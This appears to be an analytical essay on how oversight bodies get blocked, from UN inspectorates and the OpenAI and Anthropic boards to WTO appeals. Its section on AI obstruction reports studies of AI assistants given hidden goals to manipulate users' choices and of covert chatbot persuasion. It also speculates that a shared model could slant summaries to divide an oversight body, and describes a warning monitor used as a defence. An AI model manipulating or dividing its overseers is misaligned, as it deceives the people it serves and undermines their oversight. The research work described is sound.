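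The team's information comes from its eleven governments and from public sources, and it cannot verify everything in the media reports it uses. All eleven are allies or close partners of the United States. The old panel's Russian and Chinese experts slowed its work, but any finding that survived their objections was hard to dismiss. The panel could also approach governments in the Council's name, which the team can't do. North Korea has called the team "illegal" and a "ghost group", disputing its right to exist and not just its evidence. Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says some Council members also seem to think the team carries less authority than the panel did. It suggests recruiting more members and explaining more about how the team works.

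The team has tried to make up for this by giving accused governments a hearing. It notified 35 countries before publishing its report on workers, and printed the replies that contained new, substantive information. A Russian or Chinese member would do more for the team's credibility, but is very unlikely to join.

The team also has advantages that the panel lacked. Russia cannot veto its renewal or question its drafts, and its members can act on its findings. In October 2026, the members and the European Union issued a joint statement that cited the team's findings and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

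It is hard to tell whether the panel's closure led to more violations. A Seoul-based human rights group counted 3,756 sightings of large ships at five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The group blames the lack of UN oversight. But it counted all large cargo ships, whatever they carried, and 2019 was five years before the veto. Trade with Russia would probably have grown anyway. Yearly counts would show whether the increase began before the panel closed.

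### Why an expiry date favours the blocker

An inspection body with an expiring mandate closes unless the mandate is renewed. Closing UNSCOM took a new Council decision, but Russia alone could end the JIM and the North Korea panel by vetoing their renewal. It didn't have to persuade anyone that either body should close, and could say each time that it only wanted a better mandate.

Frequent renewals also expose a body to every temporary quarrel among its principals. If each renewal independently had a 5 percent chance of being vetoed, a body would have a 49 percent chance of surviving 14 annual renewals. With five-year terms, it would need two renewals in the same period and have about a 90 percent chance of surviving. The real risk of a veto varies with events, but a longer term still helps. If the Council had renewed the North Korea panel for five years in 2023, the panel could have reported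 on Russia's arms imports until 2028.

A renewal deadline weakens inspectors even if their mandate is renewed. Staff look for other jobs, as they did at the JIM in 2016, and supporters make concessions, such as the offer to keep the North Korea panel's midterm reports confidential. A body could limit the damage by guaranteeing its staff's pay for some months past the deadline and by scheduling renewals and major reports at different times, but neither measure would stop anyone determined to veto the renewal.

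The three successors show how much of an inspectorate's work others can recover afterwards.

| Body that closed | Successor | Interruption | What the successor could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM | UNMOVIC, created by the Security Council | Almost four years without inspections in Iraq | Use UNSCOM's archives and offer Iraq a way to suspend sanctions | Enter Iraq until Iraq agreed |
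| JIM | OPCW team, created by a vote of treaty members | About 29 months between the JIM's expiry and the team's first report | Attribute attacks without risking a veto | Compel evidence, or enter Syria before the government fell |
| North Korea panel | Monitoring team of eleven states | About 13 months between the panel's closure and the team's first report | Investigate Russia and support its members' own sanctions | Act in the UN's name or command the same trust |

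The eleven states got their team working fastest because they needed nobody else's consent. The OPCW team took longer, but it had a firmer legal basis and answered to an organisation that included Syria and Russia. If a blocked body belongs to a wider treaty, its supporters should probably turn to the treaty's members before setting up a separate group. None of the successors could override a hostile government, and AI inspectors would face the same limit.

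Designers could instead let a mandate continue unless members vote to end it, but governments may refuse to create such a body. Russia supported the JIM in 2015, when its mandate was temporary, and might have vetoed a permanent one. Accepting an expiry date can be necessary to get any inspectors at all, and the JIM did identify the attackers in Khan Shaykhun and Umm Hawsh before its mandate expired.

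## Can a company's AI oversight board be divided or overpowered?

A company's board has legal powers that the inspectors in Iraq and Syria lacked. It can dismiss the chief executive, and courts will uphold the decision. But the people it oversees can resign, and in an AI company they take much of the company's value with them, as OpenAI's board learned in November 2023.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

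OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. By 2023 the non-profit's board also controlled a commercial subsidiary, and investors could not vote the directors out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power, but it had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board. A majority required four votes, so any one of the four could have blocked the decision. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but its announcement gave no examples.

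Brockman resigned the same day. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, and on Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire both men to lead a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, though he had voted for the dismissal as a director three days earlier.

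Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him, including Sutskever, left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed. Bret Taylor joined as chair, along with the economist Larry Summers.

### Why the board's legal authority was not enough

The directors controlled the company but could not make anyone work there. If they had held out, they might have kept full authority over an organisation with few researchers, while those who left built the same models at Microsoft. The staff letter claimed that directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That might have been true if the work had stopped, but with Microsoft's offer it would probably have continued outside the directors' control.

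The offer also made the threat to leave much more credible. Suppose an employee's job and shares are worth 10 if the staff stay together, but only 1 if most of the others leave. If the best job elsewhere is worth 2, the employee is better off staying unless a mass departure looks at least 89 percent likely. If Microsoft offers a job worth 6, that figure falls to 44 percent. Each new signature on the letter made a mass departure look more likely to everyone else.

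Nobody knows how many of the signatories would have left. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and some people may have signed because their colleagues had. But the directors could not have found out without risking the company.

There is no public evidence that Microsoft or the staff set out to weaken oversight of AI. Microsoft had a large investment to protect. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and many were loyal to Altman or angry that nobody had explained his dismissal. They bargained hard but stated openly what they wanted and would accept, and the bargaining still removed most of the overseers.

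### Was the board overpowered, or did it act badly?

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and misinformed it about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If her account is right, the directors did what overseers are supposed to do when they cannot trust what management tells them, and people with more money and more staff support overruled them. Taylor and Summers said they did not accept her claims.

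The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board and concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had caused Altman's dismissal. It found that the directors had acted within their authority but hastily, with no warning to important partners, no full inquiry and no chance for Altman to answer their concerns. The new board owed its position to the outcome of the crisis, and OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

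Both accounts are probably right in part. A documented explanation might have kept some staff, and with them Sutskever's vote, on the directors' side. But Microsoft's offer and the planned share sale would still have given employees strong reasons to back Altman. A board that can't believe its chief executive also has no good way to know whether the company's models are safe, so the review's distinction between trust and safety is less sharp than it sounds.

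### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

The crisis led OpenAI to try to restructure itself, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. The company first proposed ending the non-profit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, pressed it to keep the non-profit in charge.

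In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a public purpose alongside its shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of it and alone appoints its directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

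The main check on individual AI models is the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. In its 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General, OpenAI also promised the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. If the committee cannot agree, a release that needs its approval is blocked by default, but a release it can only halt goes ahead.

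OpenAI's published procedure suggests the more permissive default. As Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal group assesses the risks, and the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The contract that defines the committee's approval right would show which default applies. OpenAI must give that contract to California's attorney general, but the memorandum doesn't require the company to publish it.

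The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive, along with anything else they are given about safety. These rights protect the chair from being excluded, but they help less if management also withholds information from the directors, which Toner says happened before 2023. The foundation has a partial remedy because it is entitled to reasonable access to the company's models, research and staff, and its own board makes the final decision on how much access it needs. It could use that access to commission tests that don't depend on management's reports.

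The foundation's board could weaken its own committee, because the committee's powers come from a resolution the board passed in September 2024. OpenAI has promised only to notify California's attorney general before making material changes to those powers. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Delaware required the foundation to have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, as Kolter does.

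The foundation's 26 percent stake could fund a great deal of charity, but it also means the foundation would lose money if it halted a profitable model.

California's attorney general must have 21 days' notice before OpenAI's foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, or gives up its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can use that time to hire experts at the foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court. But the notice requirement doesn't include a veto, so the change can go ahead if the attorney general does nothing. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum alone, because ending it requires both sides to agree in writing. However, the attorney general is elected, and a successor with different priorities could release the company from it.

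Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen said the foundation's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business, according to an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). The new rules partly answer this criticism by giving the committee a defined power that the 2023 board did not need to share with anyone outside. But they don't stop staff from leaving for a competitor if the foundation uses its powers.

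### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees, lets people with no financial stake in it choose most of its directors. These people are the five trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have expertise in fields such as national security, public policy and AI safety, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

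Anthropic divided votes among five classes of stock when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. The table draws on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | What its holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
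| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose |
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

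The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders' share normally decides the other three, but the trust could lose its majority in a dispute. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, explains that one of the trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. If the trust chooses someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the decision to an employee vote. The trust and the founders can therefore be sure of only three seats each, and the employees may decide who fills the seventh.

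Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that nominating committee. Nasdaq requires most listed companies to have an independent nominating committee, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. An executive whom the trust's directors are supposed to oversee therefore has a role in challenging one of the trust's choices.

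Giving employees this vote lets them resolve a dispute without threatening to resign, and they may know more about the candidates than any outsider. But they also own shares and work for the managers the board oversees. At OpenAI, nearly all the staff sided with the chief executive. Anthropic's employees might not do the same, but if the trust expects to lose the vote, it may choose a director management already accepts.

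The trust could also lose its majority if one of its seats is empty. In October 2026 one of its four board seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the blogger loops (2026) found that the chief executive broke tied votes under the charter then in force. If that rule still applies, the trustees can lose control of the board just by failing to agree on a candidate. A charter could prevent this by letting an outgoing director stay until the trust names a replacement.

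The trust had a vacancy that month, which left four trustees who could split two against two. Its membership had also changed quickly. Anthropic named the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar a trustee in January 2026, but he was not among the four whom Lichtenberg listed in October. Two of those four, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, had joined since June. Longer, staggered terms would give trustees more time to learn how the company works.

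### Who could overrule the trust?

The trust's original design let stockholders change it without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agreed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the trust, says the required majority would rise as the trust gained power over more board seats. This let the company correct mistakes in an untested arrangement while it was still small. But Anthropic did not publish the thresholds, and *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

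The evidence from 2026 does not fully settle whether stockholders can override Anthropic's trust. loops found nothing in the pre-offering charter that let other stockholders do so, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent. Any override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the securities filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If votes on an override are counted in the same way as votes on general matters, no majority can form without the founders, who hold 50.1 percent of the vote.

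The founders' share protects the company from investors who want faster profits and from hostile buyers. It gives much less protection against the founders themselves, two of whom run the company and sit on its board. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A stock. This avoids deadlock, but it could give investors influence if the founders fell out. A tie would also require at least one of the seven founders to abstain or leave, because seven votes cannot split evenly.

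The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, so a buyer could not replace every director at one meeting. The trust's share has no end date. If it somehow passed to an owner not committed to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, KSL reports.

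Those provisions let the directors put safety ahead of profit but leave them wide discretion over whether to do so. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

A decision about a dangerous model might not reach the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on releasing such a model. The board has a safety and risk committee, but in October it consisted of two directors, who would have no majority if they disagreed. The trustees are even further from the work and depend largely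 on what directors and managers tell them. Anthropic could specify which kinds of release need the board's approval and give the trustees their own right to see the test results.

### Pressure from partners without votes

Amazon and Google get no votes from their Class N stock, but a company that supplies money or computing power can pressure a board without them. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets. Delaying a model for safety reasons could reduce revenue and put some of that money at risk, even if Google agreed with the delay.

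Anthropic is better placed than many companies to resist financial pressure because it has $131 billion in cash, by Mowshowitz's estimate. He also estimates that it has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, so the cash would not last long if sales collapsed. A board could ask for contracts that suspend revenue targets while a model is on hold for safety reasons. Investors would probably want an outside evaluator to confirm the reason, because otherwise managers could blame any missed target on safety.

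### How a board could withstand a threat to leave

A board is in a stronger position if it uses a narrow power before a drastic one. Few employees would give up their jobs over a three-month delay to one model, but dismissing a popular chief executive forces everyone to take sides. The power of OpenAI's safety committee to halt a release may therefore be more useful than the foundation's power to replace the company's whole board. This works only if the committee acts before customers have contracts for the model and staff have bonuses that depend on it.

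Directors who have to dismiss a chief executive can prepare a written case, line up a successor and check that the main suppliers will keep supplying the company. OpenAI's directors had reason to tell few people, since telling Microsoft or senior staff might have let Altman organise against them before they acted. But they could have shown the evidence in confidence to a respected outsider, who could then have told the staff that the reasons were serious. That would not have persuaded everyone, but the directors needed only enough people to stay for the company to keep working.

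Making it harder for employees to leave would be a poor remedy. California law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, and resignation is one of the few ways staff can protest when a company ignores safety. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic after leaving partly over disagreements about how to develop AI safely.

A law that applied the same safety requirements to every leading developer would give employees less reason to leave over a safety decision, though they would still be free to go. If a regulator had to approve dangerous models whichever company built them, OpenAI's staff could not have got around a halt on a release by moving to Microsoft. They could still have left out of loyalty to Altman, and they might have been able to avoid the law by joining a developer in another country.

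## What could AI add to the means of obstruction?

AI could help opponents who lack the leverage of employees threatening to resign or a government with a veto, because it lets them produce comments, arguments and plausible advice with very little effort. Researchers have measured some of these effects on public agencies and ordinary people, but whether they extend to an AI inspectorate or a company board is still mostly conjecture.

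### Flooding a body with comments

Opponents could flood a public consultation before chatbots were common. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, received more than 22 million comments before it repealed "net neutrality" rules, which had stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites. Arbel (2021) reports that New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

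Fake comments came from both sides of the net neutrality debate. According to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), large internet providers paid more than $4 million to marketing firms that generated 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, about 50 cents each. The attorney general found no evidence that the providers knew of the fraud. About 7.7 million other comments, against repeal, apparently came from one college student in California, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The fakes probably didn't decide the outcome, since the commission's chairman already favoured repeal.

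Even comments that change nobody's mind take time to read. Ten officials who each read 40 comments a day need 50 working days to get through 20,000. Staff can quickly set aside identical form letters, but a language model can word every letter differently.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable outsiders linked a change in demand for a public service to AI. In almost all of them, people used AI to write text and then submitted it by hand. Some filings in German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. A few cases were organised campaigns, but most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, so a body can be overwhelmed even when no one is trying to obstruct it.

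The strain has been moderate so far. The cases can't show how much of the extra demand AI caused, because Schmitz and colleagues included only those where somebody had already blamed AI. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

An AI inspectorate might not invite public comments, but it would have to deal with papers from its members. A delegation could use AI to produce hundreds of distinct amendments, which staff would have to translate and other members would have to consider. This is conjecture, but a simple remedy would be to limit how many pages or amendments each member may submit per session, and to allow more only if several other members agree.

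### Did machine-written comments change a decision?

The strongest candidate for a case of AI-assisted obstruction is a June 2025 vote in Southern California. The region's air-quality board voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on gas heaters to encourage electric ones; two switched votes would have passed them. A campaign run through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, had emailed the board more than 20,000 opposing comments. Agency insiders thought the comments almost certainly influenced the decision, according to GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times story.

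AI may not have written the comments, however. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denied using it in this campaign. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to sue. The consultant behind the campaign said it made "a massive difference", but he said so in a sponsored article and had reason to exaggerate.

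There is better evidence of AI writing in the European Union's 2026 consultation on tobacco rules, though not of any effect on the outcome. Philip Morris put up posters in tobacco shops directing customers to an AI tool that helped them write to the European Commission. Dutch journalists ran about 65,000 of the 80,000 responses through AI-detection software. DutchNews' *Philip Morris used AI to generate public opposition to EU rules* reports that the software classed about 30 percent as AI-written. The account that Torbidoni (2026) quotes in *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* gives 35 percent.

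Philip Morris replied that users could edit the text and decide whether to send it. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of faking citizens, but almost all of the tool's 50 or so ready-made answers opposed stricter rules. The Commission said it would take AI campaigns into account when weighing the responses.

Discounting such campaigns can also hurt genuine critics. In *A story of two consultations*, Beckett, who advocates safer nicotine products, complains that the Commission's October summary covered a separate questionnaire but ignored the 82,087 free-text responses. Beckett doesn't attribute the omission to AI, but an opponent could conceivably flood a consultation just to give officials a reason to ignore it.

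Britain had more success at removing automated responses. Its health department flagged 90,835 of the 118,756 responses to a 2023 consultation on smoking and vaping as coming from bots. Almost all of the flagged responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four in five of the remaining respondents supported restrictions, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026). The department excluded the flagged responses, and the ban went ahead. The excluded responses contained only multiple-choice answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), so the automation did not extend to writing arguments. The researchers could not verify the flagging or identify the sender.

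Checking a sender's identity works best when the comment arrives. The Californian agency contacted 172 supposed senders afterwards and got five replies, three from people who knew nothing about the letters sent in their names. Verified identities would also let a body limit submissions per person. Fees deter flooding too, but Schmitz and colleagues point out that they also keep out poorer people.

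A body can also make flooding less rewarding by treating a consultation as a search for arguments instead of a poll. If staff answer each distinct argument once, repeating it adds little except reading time. AI could help group the comments, provided people check a sample of them. Elected officials will probably still notice how many comments arrive, as they seem to have done in California.

### Can a chatbot change a member's mind?

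*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Most participants spent an average of about nine minutes discussing an issue with a model that was trying to persuade them. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. In a follow-up to the first experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

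Models persuaded people best when researchers told them to supply facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. An opponent trying to split a coalition may want to tell each member something different, but this result suggests the tailoring itself would gain little.

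People in these experiments had agreed to a political conversation. To test something closer to everyday use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved another group's opinions by 0.36.

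The chatbot had few opportunities to pursue its hidden campaign. Four in ten people in that group never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added features to steer users towards economic topics. Those who were likely to see more of the arguments were no more persuaded. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

We can't infer much about diplomats from either experiment, because diplomats vote on instructions from their governments, have colleagues who check claims, and often defend interests that no conversation will change. A diplomat persuaded by a chatbot would still have to persuade a ministry. Even among the public, changing opinions is different from changing behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that talking to a persuasive AI made people 12.8 percentage points more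 likely to sign a petition, but the methods that changed opinions most did not reliably win the most signatures.

Company directors are probably more exposed, since they decide for themselves and may have no staff. An official in a small ministry who asks a chatbot to explain a technical draft is probably more exposed too, because that produces the long, focused conversation that was rare in the hidden campaign. An opponent may also only need to make members doubt each other, which could be easier than changing their views on policy. These are guesses until somebody runs similar tests on officials and directors.

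### A second AI that gives warnings

One defence is to have a second AI that monitors the conversation and can privately warn the user. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make decisions with an AI assistant that sometimes had a hidden goal, such as getting them to pick the weaker of two job candidates. Without the second AI, people's choices matched the hidden goal 65.4 percent of the time. With it, the figure fell to 30.4 percent.

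The warnings cut the manipulative assistant's success by 38 percentage points in one of the four tasks, in which participants chose a business strategy to present to a company board. In the hiring task, the drop was 19 points and not statistically significant. The 65.4 percent figure includes people who might have made the bad choice anyway, so it overstates how many the assistant persuaded.

When the assistant was honest, the warnings reduced good decisions by 8.6 percentage points. If every bad decision is equally harmful, the second model helps on balance only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. A board should therefore use it only for advice from parties with something to gain, such as a company seeking approval for a model. The second model needn't be very advanced, since a weak one cut manipulation almost as much as a strong one in simulations with AI systems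 in place of people.

### When members rely on the same model

Members of an oversight body who never talk to an opponent's chatbot may still all rely on the same AI system to summarise evidence or draft their positions. The earlier voting examples assumed that members decide independently, but a shared model would make even their honest mistakes coincide.

If declaring a model dangerous takes seven of ten votes, four members who accept the same AI system's analysis can block the declaration when that system wrongly clears a dangerous model. Nobody has to bribe or threaten those four members, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation.

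This is conjecture and has not been measured in any oversight body, but experts do use these tools. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) cites research estimating that AI had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 percent of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences soon after ChatGPT's release. The paper applies similar methods to government documents. An oversight body could use these methods to estimate how many of its members' papers AI had helped to write, though paraphrasing and translation can cause detection errors.

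The supplier of a shared model would also gain influence. The supplier might be a company that the body oversees, or a government could order it to cut off foreign customers. Schmitz and colleagues list dependence on providers among the risks of governments using AI to process applications.

Members could reduce the risk by using models from different suppliers and writing down their own conclusions before comparing them. Models trained on similar data may still make the same mistakes, so some people should read the original evidence. Reading it is expensive for small governments, but they could divide the documents and share their notes.

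Someone could also use a shared model to divide the members deliberately, for instance by having it exaggerate their differences when it summarises their proposals for one another. No case described here shows an AI system trying to divide an oversight body on its own initiative. People chose the target in the Californian and European campaigns, and researchers gave the models their goals in the experiments. But an attempt hidden in routine drafting would be hard to notice, so the lack of a case is only weak reassurance.

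Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors look for chatbots that start giving different, more political answers to the same questions. An oversight body could run a similar check by submitting one proposal through several members' accounts and comparing the summaries. A consistent slant would be a reason to stop using the system, but differences alone would not prove bad intent, because a model's answers vary anyway.

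### What a delay costs when AI changes quickly

Delay is a familiar tactic among member states, but it does more damage when the technology they want to regulate changes within months. Hackenburg and colleagues counted GPT-4o among the most advanced models in May 2025. About a year later, in simulations run between March and May 2026, Wachowiak and colleagues used it as the middle of three OpenAI models, below GPT-5.4.

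If guidance on testing AI stays useful for only one year, a six-month delay takes up half of its useful life, compared with a tenth if it stays useful for five years. Guidance that lasts one year could have gone out of date twice in the 29 months between the end of the Syria investigators' mandate and their successors' first report.

Findings about a single product can also go out of date. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o released less than eight months apart and found the newer one about a third more persuasive. If an inspectorate had taken a year to agree on a report about the first version, the second version would have replaced the first before the report was published.

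Fast change can also be a legitimate reason to wait, since a hasty rule may fit only last year's models. An opponent can exploit this by calling a rule premature one year and obsolete the next. Members could base the limits on what a model can do instead of naming particular models, and let technical staff update the tests between meetings unless a majority objects. They would then need a new political agreement only to change the limits.

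## Which designs have held up against deliberate blocking?

If technical staff can update tests unless a majority objects, updates go through by default and a blocker gains nothing by stalling. Diplomats have tried bolder versions of this idea, as well as rules that ignore a lone objector and procedures for bypassing a blocked body. Most of these designs protected the decision their designers were worried about, but opponents then targeted a more routine decision that still needed everyone's consent.

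### Reverse consensus in trade disputes

Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because members of the old trading system adopted rulings by consensus. The World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced this with reverse consensus, under which a panel's ruling is adopted unless all members, including the government that won, agree to reject it, which they have never done.

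The same rule makes it hard to stop a case from starting. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that the United States objected in November 2026 to Brazil's request for a panel on American tariffs. A defendant can do this only once. If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless all members, including Brazil, oppose it.

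Members appoint judges to the Appellate Body by ordinary consensus rather than reverse consensus, so one government can keep the seats empty. The body has seven seats and assigns three judges to each appeal. A government that loses before a panel can appeal to it, and the panel's ruling stays on hold until the appeal ends. The United States blocked the reappointment of a South Korean judge in 2016 and soon blocked all appointments. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal, and the last one's term ended in November 2020.

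A government that loses a World Trade Organization dispute can now keep the ruling on hold indefinitely by appealing to a court that has no judges. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". It in effect restores the veto that losing governments gave up in 1995. Pelc (2024), in *Institutional innovation in response to backlash*, counts 18 such appeals, eight of them by the United States.

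The United States complains that the judges created rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and at the November 2026 meeting it recalled 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The winner of a case can indeed keep a bad ruling in force alone. Pelc recounts that a former American trade official warned the Senate in 1995 that the system had "no checks and balances".

The US objection looks sincere but also very convenient. The United States began blocking appointments under Barack Obama and continued under Donald Trump and Joe Biden, and in 2023 it set out explicit demands for reform. In April 2026 it said that other members had still not addressed its "fundamental concerns", according to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026). But two months earlier, it had appealed a ruling on its own tax credits to the Appellate Body, which it was keeping empty. It did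 so at the same meeting where it blocked appointments for the 95th time, according to Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026).

*Can informal judicial norms protect against political pressure?* (Pauwelyn and Pelc, 2025) argues that tribunals exposed to political control often restrain themselves to avoid provoking it, and that the Appellate Body's early insistence on unanimous opinions was an example. The United States later cited this practice as a cause of delay. The judges had also written a rule that let a colleague whose term had ended finish pending cases, and the United States objected that only WTO members could extend a judge's term. The rule would have been much harder to attack if the members had put it in the founding agreement.

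In November 2026, Colombia proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members, about four fifths of the WTO. The WTO's rules allow voting on most matters, but according to Wolfe and Ungphakorn's *On the Rocks* (2025), members have voted only once, to admit Ecuador in 1995, and did so by mistake. Members fear that a vote on anything would lead to votes on tariffs and subsidies. Any member could also prevent a vote by blocking the meeting's agenda.

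### A substitute court for willing members

In 2020 a group of WTO members built a substitute appeals process, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), from a little-used article on arbitration in the WTO's rules. When two of them have a dispute, they agree at the start that any appeal will go to arbitration. A side that wants to appeal asks the panel to suspend its work shortly before the ruling goes to the full membership. Either side then has 20 days to file an appeal. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, have 90 days to decide it. WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA* explains that their award binds both sides without adoption by the other members, so no outsider can block it.

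Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 WTO members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). They include China, Japan, Britain and the European Union, but not the United States or India. The arrangement covers a dispute automatically only if both sides belong to it.

The arbitrators have issued two awards in six years. That is too few to judge the system by, so Pelc looked for signs that it deters governments from harming each other's trade. Using a database of trade barriers that runs to 2022, he found that members imposed fewer harmful measures on each other, and that the effect grew over time. This is encouraging, but the data cover less than three years of the arrangement, and many of the barriers broke no WTO rule. Governments that already planned to treat each other better may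 also have been more likely to join.

The MPIA also has weak points. Its members choose the pool of arbitrators by consensus, so any one of them could hold up replacements. The WTO pays the arbitrators from its ordinary budget, to which the United States is the largest contributor. The United States objected to these payments but did not fight them as hard as it could have, according to *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, an earlier version of Pelc's study. In 2025 the United States appears to have stopped paying its WTO contributions while it reviewed its membership of international organisations.

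The European Union has also given itself the power to retaliate against governments outside the MPIA that block a ruling in its favor by appealing to the WTO's defunct Appellate Body. Pelc notes that the EU had itself made such an appeal in August 2020, in a case brought by Russia. The MPIA's participants still call it temporary, and in Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026), their ministers ask for a full system that every WTO member can use.

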